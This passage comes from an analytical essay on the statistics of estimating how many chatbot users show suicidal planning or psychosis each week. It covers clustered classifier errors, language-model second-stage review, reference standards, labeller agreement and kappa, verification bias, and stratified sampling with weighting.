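Sensitivity also rises with the number of crisis messages a person writes. If the classifier catches half of all crisis messages, again independently, it catches 50% of the people who write one and 97% of those who write five, so it is most likely to miss someone who mentions a plan once and then closes the app.

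#### When errors cluster

In practice, the classifier's errors on one user's messages are not independent. Someone writing a crime novel may trigger it twenty times in a week, while someone asking for recipes never does. For a given error rate per message, this clustering means fewer people are wrongly flagged. Suppose each of the service's 800 million users sends 100 harmless messages, and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000. That produces 800,000 false flags. If the errors were independent, they would fall on almost 800,000 people, a false positive rate per user of about 0.1%. If each affected user collects ten, only 80,000 people are wrongly flagged, and the rate falls to 0.01%.

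In the extreme case, the classifier wrongly flags every message from a few users and none from anyone else, so the rate per user equals the rate per message, 0.001%. The same message-level error rate can therefore produce user-level rates that differ by a factor of 100. An analyst can't calculate one from the other and has to check the errors on whole user-weeks.

OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, suggest that its flags cluster within users. If both figures come from the same message flags, and the average user sent, say, 28 messages a week, each flagged user had four flagged messages on average. Independent errors at the same rate per message would have given almost 0.3% of users a single flag. The clustering doesn't show that the flags are correct, because a long roleplay would produce several flagged messages, as a real episode would.

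Clustering also limits the benefit of counting users only after two flagged messages. If errors were independent, this rule would cut the chance of falsely counting someone who sends 100 messages from one in 1,000 to about one in two million. But it still counts the novelist with twenty flags, and it misses everyone who states a plan only once. The novelist will probably be flagged again the next week, so averaging several weeks of data won't remove the error.

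Bryan and Lurye report that alerts in the Vancouver schools accumulated over one year to cover nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, about one student in four was the subject of an alert. Many of these alerts were serious, so 10% is not a false positive rate, and the arts students may differ from others in ways that matter. But students who write more stories and poems would probably also trigger more false alarms.

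Dobi and colleagues deal with a related problem at Pinterest, where their system estimates the share of views that go to violating posts. If the labeller makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts, its error rate has to be weighted by views, and a test set chosen for convenience will give the wrong rate. The system has measured this share daily for more than a year, but they leave estimating the share of daily users who saw at least one violating post to future work.

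### Second-stage review by a language model

A common way to reduce false flags is to run a second, more precise classifier on everything the first one flags. Ash's safety classifier works this way. According to Stamatis and colleagues, a fast model tuned for high recall picks out possibly relevant messages, and a slower language model then checks them, prioritizing precision. Running the slower model only on those messages keeps the cost down.

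A false flag from the first stage is counted only if the reviewer confirms it, so the final false positive rate is the first-stage rate multiplied by the share of false flags that the reviewer confirms. Suppose the first stage wrongly flags 1% of users. The final rate is 0.02% if the reviewer confirms 2% of these false flags, and 0.2% if it confirms 20%.

The 2% might come from a test on ordinary conversations, but the reviewer receives the ones that the first stage got wrong. Many of these contain fiction, song lyrics or idioms that a second model may misread in the same way, so a pass rate of 20% would not be surprising.

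Misses also accumulate across the two stages, because the reviewer never receives the episodes that the first stage missed and rejects some of those that the first stage caught. The next table assumes a true prevalence of 0.05%, a first stage with 95% sensitivity and a reviewer that passes 90% of the correct flags.

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Apparent prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
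| First stage only | 95% | 1% | 1.05% | 5% |
| Reviewer passes 2% of false flags | 85.5% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 68% |
| Reviewer passes 20% of false flags | 85.5% | 0.2% | 0.24% | 18% |

Even the weaker reviewer is much better than none, but the estimate is still almost five times too high. An analyst who assumed the 2% would believe the estimate was nearly right.

A second model may often repeat the first one's mistakes, though the evidence comes from a different task. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two fast classifiers and several language models grade 5,003 items with known human judgments, such as essays and chatbot replies judged against a criterion. On the mistakes each classifier was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time for one classifier and 86.5% for the other, compared with about 50%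 if the errors had been independent. More expensive models repeated the errors too. Passing uncertain cases from a fast classifier to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

These percentages suggest that the 2% is optimistic, but they can't serve as pass rates for crisis flags, because grading an essay is a different task and the classifiers' most confident mistakes are the hardest to catch. Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even between companies. Adding reviewers has diminishing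 returns for the same reason. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculated that ten language-model judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Running the same model again removes only the errors that vary from run to run. In the Ash audit, the language model judged every session four times. In September 2025, clinicians reviewed the sessions that the model had flagged at least once and the safety classifier had missed, and they found no suicidal or self-harm content in 231 of 276. They couldn't keep up with the reviews, so in December the team required three flags out of four. Clinicians then rejected 33 of 68 sessions. These shares don't measure the model's overall precision, because the clinicians didn't review sessions that the safety classifier had also caught. But the model had wrongly flagged each of the five false positives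 in the random sample of 600 in at least three of the four runs.

People reviewing flags can also let false alarms through. Gaggle's employees check the algorithm's alerts before the company contacts a school, yet the Lawrence officials still dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts that reached them. An employee who sees a screenshot may not know that the text is homework. A person or model reviewing the same excerpt as the first stage has little chance of correcting a mistake that only the surrounding context would reveal. To find the real pass rate, the analyst has to sample the first stage's false flags and count how many the reviewer lets through.

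## What a label can be checked against

The worked examples so far assumed that someone knew which user-weeks contained an episode. On a real service, the analyst has to choose a reference standard, and the options range from rereading the text to waiting for a hospital record. These standards measure different things, so the choice determines what the final percentage means.

### Four reference standards

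| Reference standard | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers apply a written policy to the text | Whether the user wrote something that meets the definition | Whether the user meant it |
| A clinician reads the transcript | How serious the situation looks to a professional from the text alone | What the clinician would have learned by asking questions |
| The user completes a validated questionnaire or interview | The symptoms or intentions the user reports for a set period | Whatever the user conceals, and how they were at other times |
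| The analyst looks up later events, such as an attempt or emergency visit | Whether recorded harm followed | Whether someone who came to no recorded harm was in danger |

Suppose a user writes "I'm going to kill myself on Saturday." That user-week is positive under the written definition of an episode given earlier. Even if no one makes a mistake, a clinician who reads the whole conversation might judge the risk to be moderate, the user might deny any plan in an interview on Monday, and the user's medical records might never mention an attempt.

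The PHQ-9 is a validated questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks, with nine items scored from 0 to 3. The last item is about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm, and the PHQ-8 leaves it out. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, also validated, is better suited to counting suicidal planning. The interviewer asks first about a wish to be dead, then about active suicidal thoughts, methods, intent and a specific plan, with separate questions about behaviour.

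The written policy is the natural standard for a count of users who write about suicidal planning, because the count is defined by what users write. It is also the only standard practical to apply to thousands of conversations. Labellers still need to see each user's whole week of conversations. OpenAI has warned that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", so labels on single messages will miss some episodes.

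A classifier can agree well with one standard and poorly with another. Suppose 60% of users with a suicide plan write about it, and the classifier flags 90% of those who do. It then catches 54% of all users with a plan. Rereading transcripts could identify some of the users who wrote about their plan but weren't flagged, but not the 40% who didn't write about it.

Interviews can produce the opposite error, missing a crisis that appears in the conversations. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If a researcher had checked a correct flag on her conversations against what she told her therapist, the flag would have counted as a false positive.

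### Depression scores and chat histories

Very few studies connect chatbot conversations with a clinical measure of the user. The largest so far, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), covers 187,093 conversations donated by 766 ChatGPT users in the US, UK and Canada, who were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The participants also completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, and 195 of them (25%) scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms.

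On average, mental health conversations made up 5.7% of ChatGPT conversations for participants above the threshold and 3.1% for those below it. Use between 11 pm and 5 am made up 14.2% and 9.7%, respectively. But the two groups' usage overlapped heavily, and the lower-scoring group was about three times as large. It probably produced more than half of the mental health conversations, so a topic label alone would mostly pick out people below the threshold.

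The team then tried to predict from language alone who scored 10 or more. The best model used counts of word categories in the user's own messages and reached an AUROC of 0.591. Given one random participant from each group, it would rank the high scorer above the other 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its default threshold, it flagged roughly 280 people, about 95 of them correctly (a precision of 0.341), and missed the other 100 who scored 10 or more (a recall of 0.487). Picking participants at random would have given a precision of about 25%.

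Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the link between word statistics from chat histories and PHQ-8 scores is too weak for screening, which seems right. If a lab published the share of users who "sound depressed", that figure would be only loosely related to the share who are depressed. The study may understate what is possible because its statistics were fairly simple and covered whole chat histories, while the PHQ-8 covers only two weeks. A language model that reads the most recent conversations might do better, but the study did not test one.

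The result doesn't directly test whether a classifier can detect explicit suicidal planning. The PHQ-8 has no question about suicide, so nobody knows which participants had a plan. Depression is also a different kind of target, because a depressed person can use ChatGPT for months to fix spreadsheets without showing any sign of it, whereas explicit planning is in the text by definition. And the sample is far too small, since at OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, only about one of the 766 participants would have shown signs of such planning in a given week.

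Other attempts to connect conversations with a person's condition have had either the transcripts or clinical records, but not both. Moore and colleagues had complete logs from 19 people, and journalists had confirmed some of the events described in them, but the study did not include diagnoses or medical outcomes. They also cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but did not have the transcripts.

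### How far people agree about a transcript

Most validation relies on people reading text, so it matters how often they agree. Several studies from 2026 measured this. In *Between Help and Harm*, four experts sorted 206 pieces of user text from public mental health datasets into six types of crisis or "no crisis". In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 transcripts of chatbots talking to simulated patients. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three clinicians rated the same 20 posts on a four-level scale of suicide risk.

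Two studies are more relevant to psychosis. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which builds on the method of Moore and colleagues, three people judged whether chat messages endorsed a delusion. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists diagnosed patients from clinical notes.

| Study | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Between Help and Harm* | Type of crisis, or none | Kappa 0.55; pairs of experts agreed on 58–72% |
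| Vowels and colleagues | Identifying suicide risk, where present | Pairs of clinicians agreed on 81.7% |
| Vowels and colleagues | Severity of suicide risk | Pairs of clinicians agreed on 65.7% |
| *Beyond the Flag* | Level of suicide risk | Weighted kappa 0.94–0.96 |
| *The Dynamics of Delusion* | Whether a user message endorses a delusion | Kappa 0.53 |
| *Ask Before You Diagnose* | Paranoid schizophrenia | Both psychiatrists chose it in 69.3% of cases where at least one did |

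The weighted kappas of 0.94–0.96 aren't comparable with the other, much lower figures, because weighting gives partial credit for near misses. With the quadratic weights used here, a disagreement of one level on a four-level scale counts only a ninth as much as a disagreement of three levels. As *Beyond the Flag* warns, the sample of only 20 posts also leaves a wide interval around each kappa, and the other 496 labels come from one clinician.

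People seem to agree better on whether suicide is an issue than on how serious the risk is. In *Between Help and Harm*, experts rarely confused suicidal ideation with another label, but when one chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. In the study by Vowels and colleagues, clinicians graded the severity of four risks and agreed least on suicide. This is a problem for counting planning or intent, because separating planning from ideation requires a judgement of severity. A count of all suicidal ideation would be higher, but the conversations might be easier to label consistently.

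The standard for psychosis is weaker still. Most of the psychiatrists' disagreements were about whether the notes contained enough information for any diagnosis, and clinical notes usually contain more than a chat does. The 69.3% agreement on schizophrenia is a strict measure because it ignores cases where neither psychiatrist chose that diagnosis, but the same measure gave 92.4% for moderate recurrent depression. Someone labelling a chat also has to decide whether an odd claim is false, and a user who complains that a neighbour is watching them may be right. The labels behind OpenAI's 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania are probably less reliable than those behind its 0.15% for suicide.

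Studies often compare a language model's agreement with an expert consensus to the experts' agreement with each other. This comparison favors the model, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks and almost any competent rater will agree with it more often than with a single colleague. In the *K-Bench* study, an automated judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. A fair test would compare the judge's agreement with the consensus to that of a clinician who had no part in forming it.

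A model's labels can be consistent without being accurate. The model that labelled the test set for *Between Help and Harm* gave almost the same labels in three runs (kappa 0.94), but its average kappa with the experts was 0.65.

Some agreement figures, such as OpenAI's 71–77%, are about the chatbot's replies rather than the user's condition. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) likewise reports a reliability of 0.80 between a language model and clinicians, who rated the safety of chatbots in 90 simulated conversations. OpenAI's range is also hard to interpret without knowing the share of replies that clinicians approved of. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if they approved of half the replies, but only 0.19 if they approved of 80%.

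### Why agreement looks high when episodes are rare

Two labellers who mark every conversation negative without reading it will agree 100% of the time. Kappa is meant to deal with this by subtracting the agreement that labellers would reach by chance if each handed out positives and negatives at their usual rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. In Moore and colleagues' random sample of 280 messages, all three raters agreed 87.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.555. Their published counts show that pairs of raters agreed 91.9% of the time. Because only about 10% of the ratings were positive, chance agreement was already 81.8%. Kappa is the raters' 10.1-point improvement over chance divided by the 18.2 points that were possible, which gives 0.555.

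In the same counts, the raters were unanimous on only 13 of the 25 messages that most of them considered positive (52%), compared with 233 of the 255 that most considered negative (91%). Agreement on positive messages matters much more for estimating a rare rate.

The problem gets worse as episodes become rarer. In the next table, two hypothetical labellers each catch 80% of episodes and wrongly mark 1% of other user-weeks as episodes, and their errors are independent.

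| True prevalence | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.0% | 51.8% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 97.7% | 96.5% | 0.35 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.06 |

The labellers are equally skilled in every row. As prevalence falls, raw agreement rises because more of the conversations are easy negatives, while kappa falls almost to zero. The low kappa reflects a real problem with the labels. With a 1% false positive rate and a prevalence of 0.1%, each labeller makes about 12 false marks for every episode they find, as would a classifier with the same error rates.

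Kappa also depends on how researchers choose the sample. Half of the 560 messages in Moore and colleagues' validation were ones their language model had marked as matching a code, and the other half were random. Kappa was 0.44 in the first half, 0.56 in the random half and 0.61 for the two combined. The combined figure is higher than either part because it also reflects the labellers' agreement in marking many more positives in the first half than in the random half. An analyst who quotes a kappa should therefore also report how many items both labellers marked positive, how many both marked negative and how many they disagreed on.

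### Labellers miss rare cases

Even a high kappa doesn't rule out mistakes that all the labellers share. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in medical images in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In one experiment, students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51.1% of those pictures, despite knowing in advance that 10% were cancerous.

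The usual remedy is to have several people label each item and take the majority verdict. In this condition, a majority of seven missed even more. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each labeller recognises an episode with probability p, and their judgements are independent, a majority of three recognises it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Adding labellers to a majority vote helps catch episodes only if each labeller is more likely than not to recognise one. If each catches fewer than half of episodes, the majority catches fewer than a single labeller would. For example, if each labeller independently catches 40% of episodes, a majority vote of three labellers catches 35% and a majority vote of seven catches 29%.

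Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 users of a medical labelling app. One in five of the images they had to label was cancerous. The app also included images with known answers so that it could give feedback. When the researchers raised the cancerous share of these feedback images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms. The researchers also tried keeping that share at 20%, asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, combining nine people's answers, and recalibrating them using the feedback images. This method missed about 9% of cases, compared with 28% for yes-or-no votes, and had a false alarm rate of about 3%.

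These results are from cell images, and a statement like "I'm going to kill myself" is surely easier to recognise than a cancerous cell. But 10% is a hundred times the rate in a typical crisis count, and someone who has read 900 conversations about recipes and homework may well be skimming by then. The remedies also need care, because a 3% false alarm rate is excellent when one image in five is positive but far too high for a crisis count.

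The prevalence effect also makes it risky to label flagged and unflagged conversations in separate batches. Labellers who expect to find nothing in the unflagged batch will probably miss more there, and every episode they miss makes the classifier's sensitivity look higher than it is. Shuffling the two batches together and hiding the flags is safer. Inserting some known episodes lets the analyst measure how many the labellers miss.

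### What an imperfect standard does to the error rates

In the hypothetical service described earlier, 100,000 user-weeks contain 100 episodes, and the classifier raises 200 flags, 80 of which are correct. Labellers read every user-week. They recognise 70 of the 100 episodes and wrongly mark 50 of the other 99,900 user-weeks, so more than 99.9% of their labels are correct.

Suppose first that the labellers' mistakes are independent of the classifier's. They then confirm 56 of the 80 correct flags and almost none of the 120 false ones. Now suppose that the mistakes overlap. All 70 episodes that the labellers recognise are among the 80 that the classifier caught, and the classifier also flagged 40 of the 50 user-weeks that they wrongly mark, perhaps because the same convincing fiction caused both errors.

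| | True value | Measured, unrelated mistakes | Measured, overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 47% | 92% |
| Precision | 40% | 28% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 0.12% | 0.14% | 0.09% |

The classifier is the same in all three columns. Labeling mistakes unrelated to the classifier's own make it look much worse than it is, and mistakes that overlap with the classifier's make it look better. Measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 47% mostly because of the 50 wrong marks. The classifier rightly left nearly all of those user-weeks unflagged, but each of these counts as a miss. The effect is large because only 100 of the 100,000 user-weeks contain an episode.

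A labeller may make the same mistakes as the classifier. This is a particular risk when the labeller is another language model, because language models often make the same errors. It can also happen when people see the classifier's output before choosing a label.

Multiplying the 200 flags by the measured precision and dividing by the measured sensitivity gives 120 episodes with either set of mistakes. The labellers marked 120 user-weeks, but the true number is 100. Correcting for the classifier's errors can recover the labellers' count, but it doesn't correct the labellers' own mistakes. Some statistical models estimate the classifier's and labellers' error rates together without a reference standard, but they require assumptions about how the errors are related.

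### Later events as a check

A suicide attempt or a death seems like a more objective standard than anyone's opinion of a transcript, but decades of research on predicting these events from medical records and questionnaires have had discouraging results. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* summarises a review by Belsher and colleagues (2019) of prediction models from five countries. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but their accuracy in predicting future events was 0.01 or less, meaning that at most about 1% of the people a typical model singled out went on to die by suicide. The 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that predicted no suicides would be right about nearly everyone.

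Newer methods still have low precision. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies published up to April 2025, found sensitivities of 45–82% and specificities of 91–95%. Precision was 6–17% at the rates of suicide and self-harm in the studies, and 0.1% in a low-prevalence population. The 0.1% assumes a positive likelihood ratio of 10, meaning a positive result multiplies the odds of the event by ten. If one person in 10,000 will have the event, a positive result raises the chance to only about one in 1,000.

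Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, don't accept that this makes the models useless. When the aim is to decide whom to help, they make a good argument that critics focus too much on precision, that a probability for each person is more useful than a label of high or low risk, and that the right threshold depends on the clinical context.

For counting episodes, the low precision matters because it shows that later events are a poor standard for judging whether a flag was correct. Most people who write about a suicide plan will not die by suicide in the following months, but their user-weeks are still episodes. Some may survive because of the flag, for example if it led the chatbot to suggest a crisis line that they then called. An analyst who used deaths as the reference standard would count these correct flags as false positives.

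The records also miss some attempts. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* notes that its hospital data lack attempts that nobody reported and fatal first attempts, which were never entered in the patient's record. If the records contain only half of all attempts, half of the correct predictions will be counted as false alarms.

Later events are more useful for comparing groups. If flagged users later made attempts at, say, 20 times the rate of unflagged users with similar characteristics, that would be good evidence that the flags pick out people in danger, even if the great majority of flagged users never made an attempt. The comparison would not give a sensitivity or a false positive rate for explicit planning.

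### Asking users directly

To learn whether flagged users are suicidal, a researcher could interview a sample of flagged and unflagged users with the Columbia scale. This would be the most informative study on this list, but it is hard to do for good reasons.

One difficulty is the number of interviews needed. On the hypothetical service, the classifier missed 20 episodes among 99,800 unflagged user-weeks, or one in about 5,000. Finding 50 such people would take roughly 250,000 interviews. Interviewing only flagged users would take far fewer, but it could measure only precision because it would leave out the people the classifier missed.

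Informed consent requires telling users why they were selected, which reveals that the company has scanned their conversations for signs of suicide. Some users will find that alarming. Those who agree to an interview may also differ from those who decline. Of the 200 flagged users, 80 had an episode. If 20% of those 80 and 50% of the other 120 agree, the researcher interviews 16 people who had an episode and 60 who didn't. The measured precision is then 21%, although the true value is 40%.

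An interviewer working for a chatbot company would also have to respond if a participant described a specific plan to harm themselves that weekend. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not at that time refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy, and noted that a human therapist would have to report a client who was a danger to themselves. A responsible study would need clinicians on call and a consent form that explains when they would break confidentiality. Both would protect participants, but the warning would lead some to hide what the study is meant to measure.

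By the time a user agrees to an interview, the crisis may have ended or worsened. The interviewer therefore has to ask about the week of the flag and rely on the user's memory of a distressing time.

Sehgal and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by recruiting people without regard to flags and asking them to donate their histories. Participants knew from the start what they were sharing, and nobody had to contact a stranger about a flag. The same design could use the Columbia scale instead of the PHQ-8, as long as someone followed up on worrying answers. Rarity is again the obstacle, because if 0.15% of participants wrote about suicidal planning in a given week, the study would need about 67,000 participants to find 100 who did.

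A smaller study could recruit people in treatment after a suicidal crisis and ask for their chat histories. It could estimate how many of them had written about a plan beforehand, and how many of those the classifier flagged. It could not estimate the false positive rate for ordinary users because it would not include any.

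## Drawing the sample to be labelled

Because interviews with users are hard to arrange, most analysts will settle for labelling transcripts. They can't label all of them, so they need a probability sample, in which every user-week has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Conversations that users complained about, or that a reviewer happened to come across, have no known chance of selection, so analysts can't estimate a rate from them.

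### Simple random sampling

The simplest probability sample gives every user-week the same chance. If labellers read n user-weeks and the true prevalence is θ, they should find about nθ episodes. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Dividing by θ, and dropping 1 − θ because it is almost exactly 1, gives the relative standard error:

relative standard error ≈ 1/√(nθ)

The precision of the estimate therefore depends on how many episodes the sample contains. With 100 expected episodes, the relative standard error is 10%, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 20% above and below the estimate.

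| Expected episodes | Relative standard error | Labels needed at θ = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 20,000 |
| 25 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 200,000 |
| 400 | 5% | 800,000 |

Labelling 200,000 user-weeks at five minutes each would take one person about eight years. Even with a sample that size from each of two consecutive weeks, an analyst couldn't reliably tell a rate of 0.05% in the first from 0.06% in the second. The samples would contain about 100 and 120 episodes, and the difference of 20 has a standard error of about 15.

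Estimates from small validation samples are much less precise than they look. The six positives among the 600 random Ash sessions give a prevalence estimate with a relative standard error of about 40%. The language model flagged all six, but a model with a true sensitivity of only 61% would flag all six one time in 20.

Language models can label far more conversations than people can. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used them to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In 0.048% of conversations, they found evidence that a user had actually adopted a distorted view of reality. The 95% interval is 0.045% to 0.052%, which matches the formula for about 720 positive conversations, but it covers only sampling error. If the model wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000,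 the true rate would be below the interval. Researchers still have to measure the model's errors against a better standard, and because those labels are more expensive, they again face the problem of finding enough rare cases.

### Why labels on flagged user-weeks can't give sensitivity

Labelling only the flagged user-weeks yields far more episodes per label, but it measures only the classifier's precision, not its sensitivity. Suppose a service has one million user-weeks and the classifier flags 5,000 of them (0.5%). Labellers confirm 500 of the flags as episodes, so the precision is 10% and the flagged group contributes episodes equal to 0.05% of all user-weeks. To calculate sensitivity, the analyst also needs the number of episodes the classifier missed, all of which are among the other 995,000 user-weeks.

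| Episodes among unflagged user-weeks | Sensitivity | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 0.15% |

The labels on flagged user-weeks fit every row equally well, and labelling more of them wouldn't help to choose between the rows.

Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than patients who test negative. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary people scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

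Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 of them with normal scans represent 400 people, so their five cancers represent about 50. Scaling up the group with abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 cancers. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are like those who didn't. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, therefore repeat the advice to examine a random share of the people who test negative. In their own prostate cancer data, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one of them had a biopsy, because a computer system had detected a lesion. An AI company would have a similar problem if it read unflagged conversations only after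 a complaint or a lawsuit.

According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, measured precision is unbiased if the choice of which cases to verify depends only on the test result. But if reviewers read the most alarming flagged conversations first and stop when they run out of time, the measured precision will be too high.

These mistakes are common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites two reviews. One found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976–1980, and the other found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

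### How many unflagged user-weeks to label

Suppose the analyst labels 3,000 random unflagged user-weeks and finds no episodes. The estimated rate for that group is zero, but a sample this small could easily miss rare episodes. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as the "rule of 3" in drug safety.

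With 3,000 labels, the upper limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 missed episodes. The flagged group contributes 0.05%, so the total could be as high as 0.15%, three times the rate from the flagged group alone. Labelling every flagged user-week would not reduce this uncertainty.

To lower the limit to 0.005%, the analyst would have to label 60,000 unflagged user-weeks and find no episodes. The total rate would then be at most about 0.055%, and the classifier's sensitivity would be at least 91%. But finding no episodes is the best case. If the rate among unflagged user-weeks were 0.005%, the sample would contain three episodes on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 5%.

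Mistaken labels also affect the estimate more in this group. When 3,000 user-weeks represent 995,000, each one counts for about 332. A labeller who mistakes one short story for a real plan adds 332 episodes to the estimate, raising it by 0.03 percentage points. A second labeller should check every positive found in this group, along with some of the negatives, so that the checks can add missed episodes as well as remove false ones.

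The number of conversations to check depends on how rare the target is. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental health conversations for testing chatbots, a language model screened a larger collection and three clinicians reviewed its choices. They also reviewed 150 conversations that the model had rejected, without knowing which ones those were. If the clinicians included more than 5% of the rejected conversations, the team ran another search. This is a sensible way to build a test set, but 150 conversations are too few to check a crisis count, because even if none were positive, the upper limit on the rate among rejected conversations would be 2%.

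Sharma and colleagues used a small model to remove 78% of the conversations before a stronger model classified the rest. When they checked what the small model had removed, they found that it had discarded about 12% of the conversations with any moderate or severe sign. They reported severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If the screening also removed 12% of these severe cases, the corrected rate would be about 0.086%, although it probably removed a smaller share of them.

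OpenAI's October 2025 post doesn't mention any check of unflagged conversations, so its weekly percentages may leave out the users its classifier missed.

### Weighting an uneven sample

The analyst can sample flagged user-weeks more heavily and correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, which counts each labelled user-week as one divided by its chance of selection. A user-week with a one-in-50 chance counts as 50 if selected and zero otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore one, so the oversampling doesn't bias the estimated total.

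For the hypothetical service, the analyst can use the classifier's score to divide the unflagged user-weeks into a group just below the threshold and a much larger low-scoring group. This is stratified sampling, and the steps are:

1. Choose how many user-weeks to draw from each group, then draw them at random.
2. Divide the group's size by the number drawn to get the weight.
3. Multiply the episodes found in each group by its weight.
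4. Add up the results and divide by the total number of user-weeks.

| Score group | User-weeks | Labelled | Weight | Episodes found | Estimated episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Just below threshold | 95,000 | 1,900 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Low | 900,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,900 | | 102 | 600 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.06%. Without weights, it would be 102 out of 5,900, or 1.7%, 29 times as high. The low group is still the weak point, because a single episode there would have raised the estimated count from 600 to 900.

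*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, keeps its samples separate. Its proportional sample of 1,227 user messages contains 40 that require memory of earlier conversations, or about 3%. A second sample contains 364 more, chosen because they require memory. Pooling the two without weights would have raised the rate to about 25%, so the paper calculates rates for ordinary traffic from the first sample alone. An analyst could use both samples by weighting the messages, but only if every message's chance of selection is known.

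#### Dividing the labels between groups

Most of the labels should usually go to unflagged conversations, even though almost none of them contain an episode. A rule published by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934 divides a fixed number of labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no label, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate in that group. The next table applies the rule to 20,000 labels and the two original groups, flagged and unflagged. Its standard errors are approximate, especially when the sample contains very few missed episodes.

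| | Classifier misses 50 episodes | Classifier misses 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 0.055% | 0.10% |
| Best share of labels for the unflagged group | 82% | 94% |
| Relative standard error, simple random sample | 30% | 22% |
| Relative standard error, best split | 11% | 17% |

Stratifying helps a lot when the classifier misses few episodes. A simple random sample would need about 150,000 labels to match the 11% in the first column. The gain is modest when the classifier misses half the episodes. The analyst doesn't know in advance what share the classifier misses, so a small pilot sample of unflagged user-weeks is worth labelling.

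Psychiatric researchers have long used the same approach in two-phase surveys, which follow a cheap questionnaire with an expensive interview. For *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity*, an Australian survey, researchers interviewed 1,825 people who had screened positive for psychosis and 164 who had screened negative. *Study protocol*, a plan for measuring autism among psychiatric inpatients, bases each patient's chance of an interview on their questionnaire score instead of using a single cut-off. The interview results are then weighted to estimate the rate among all patients.

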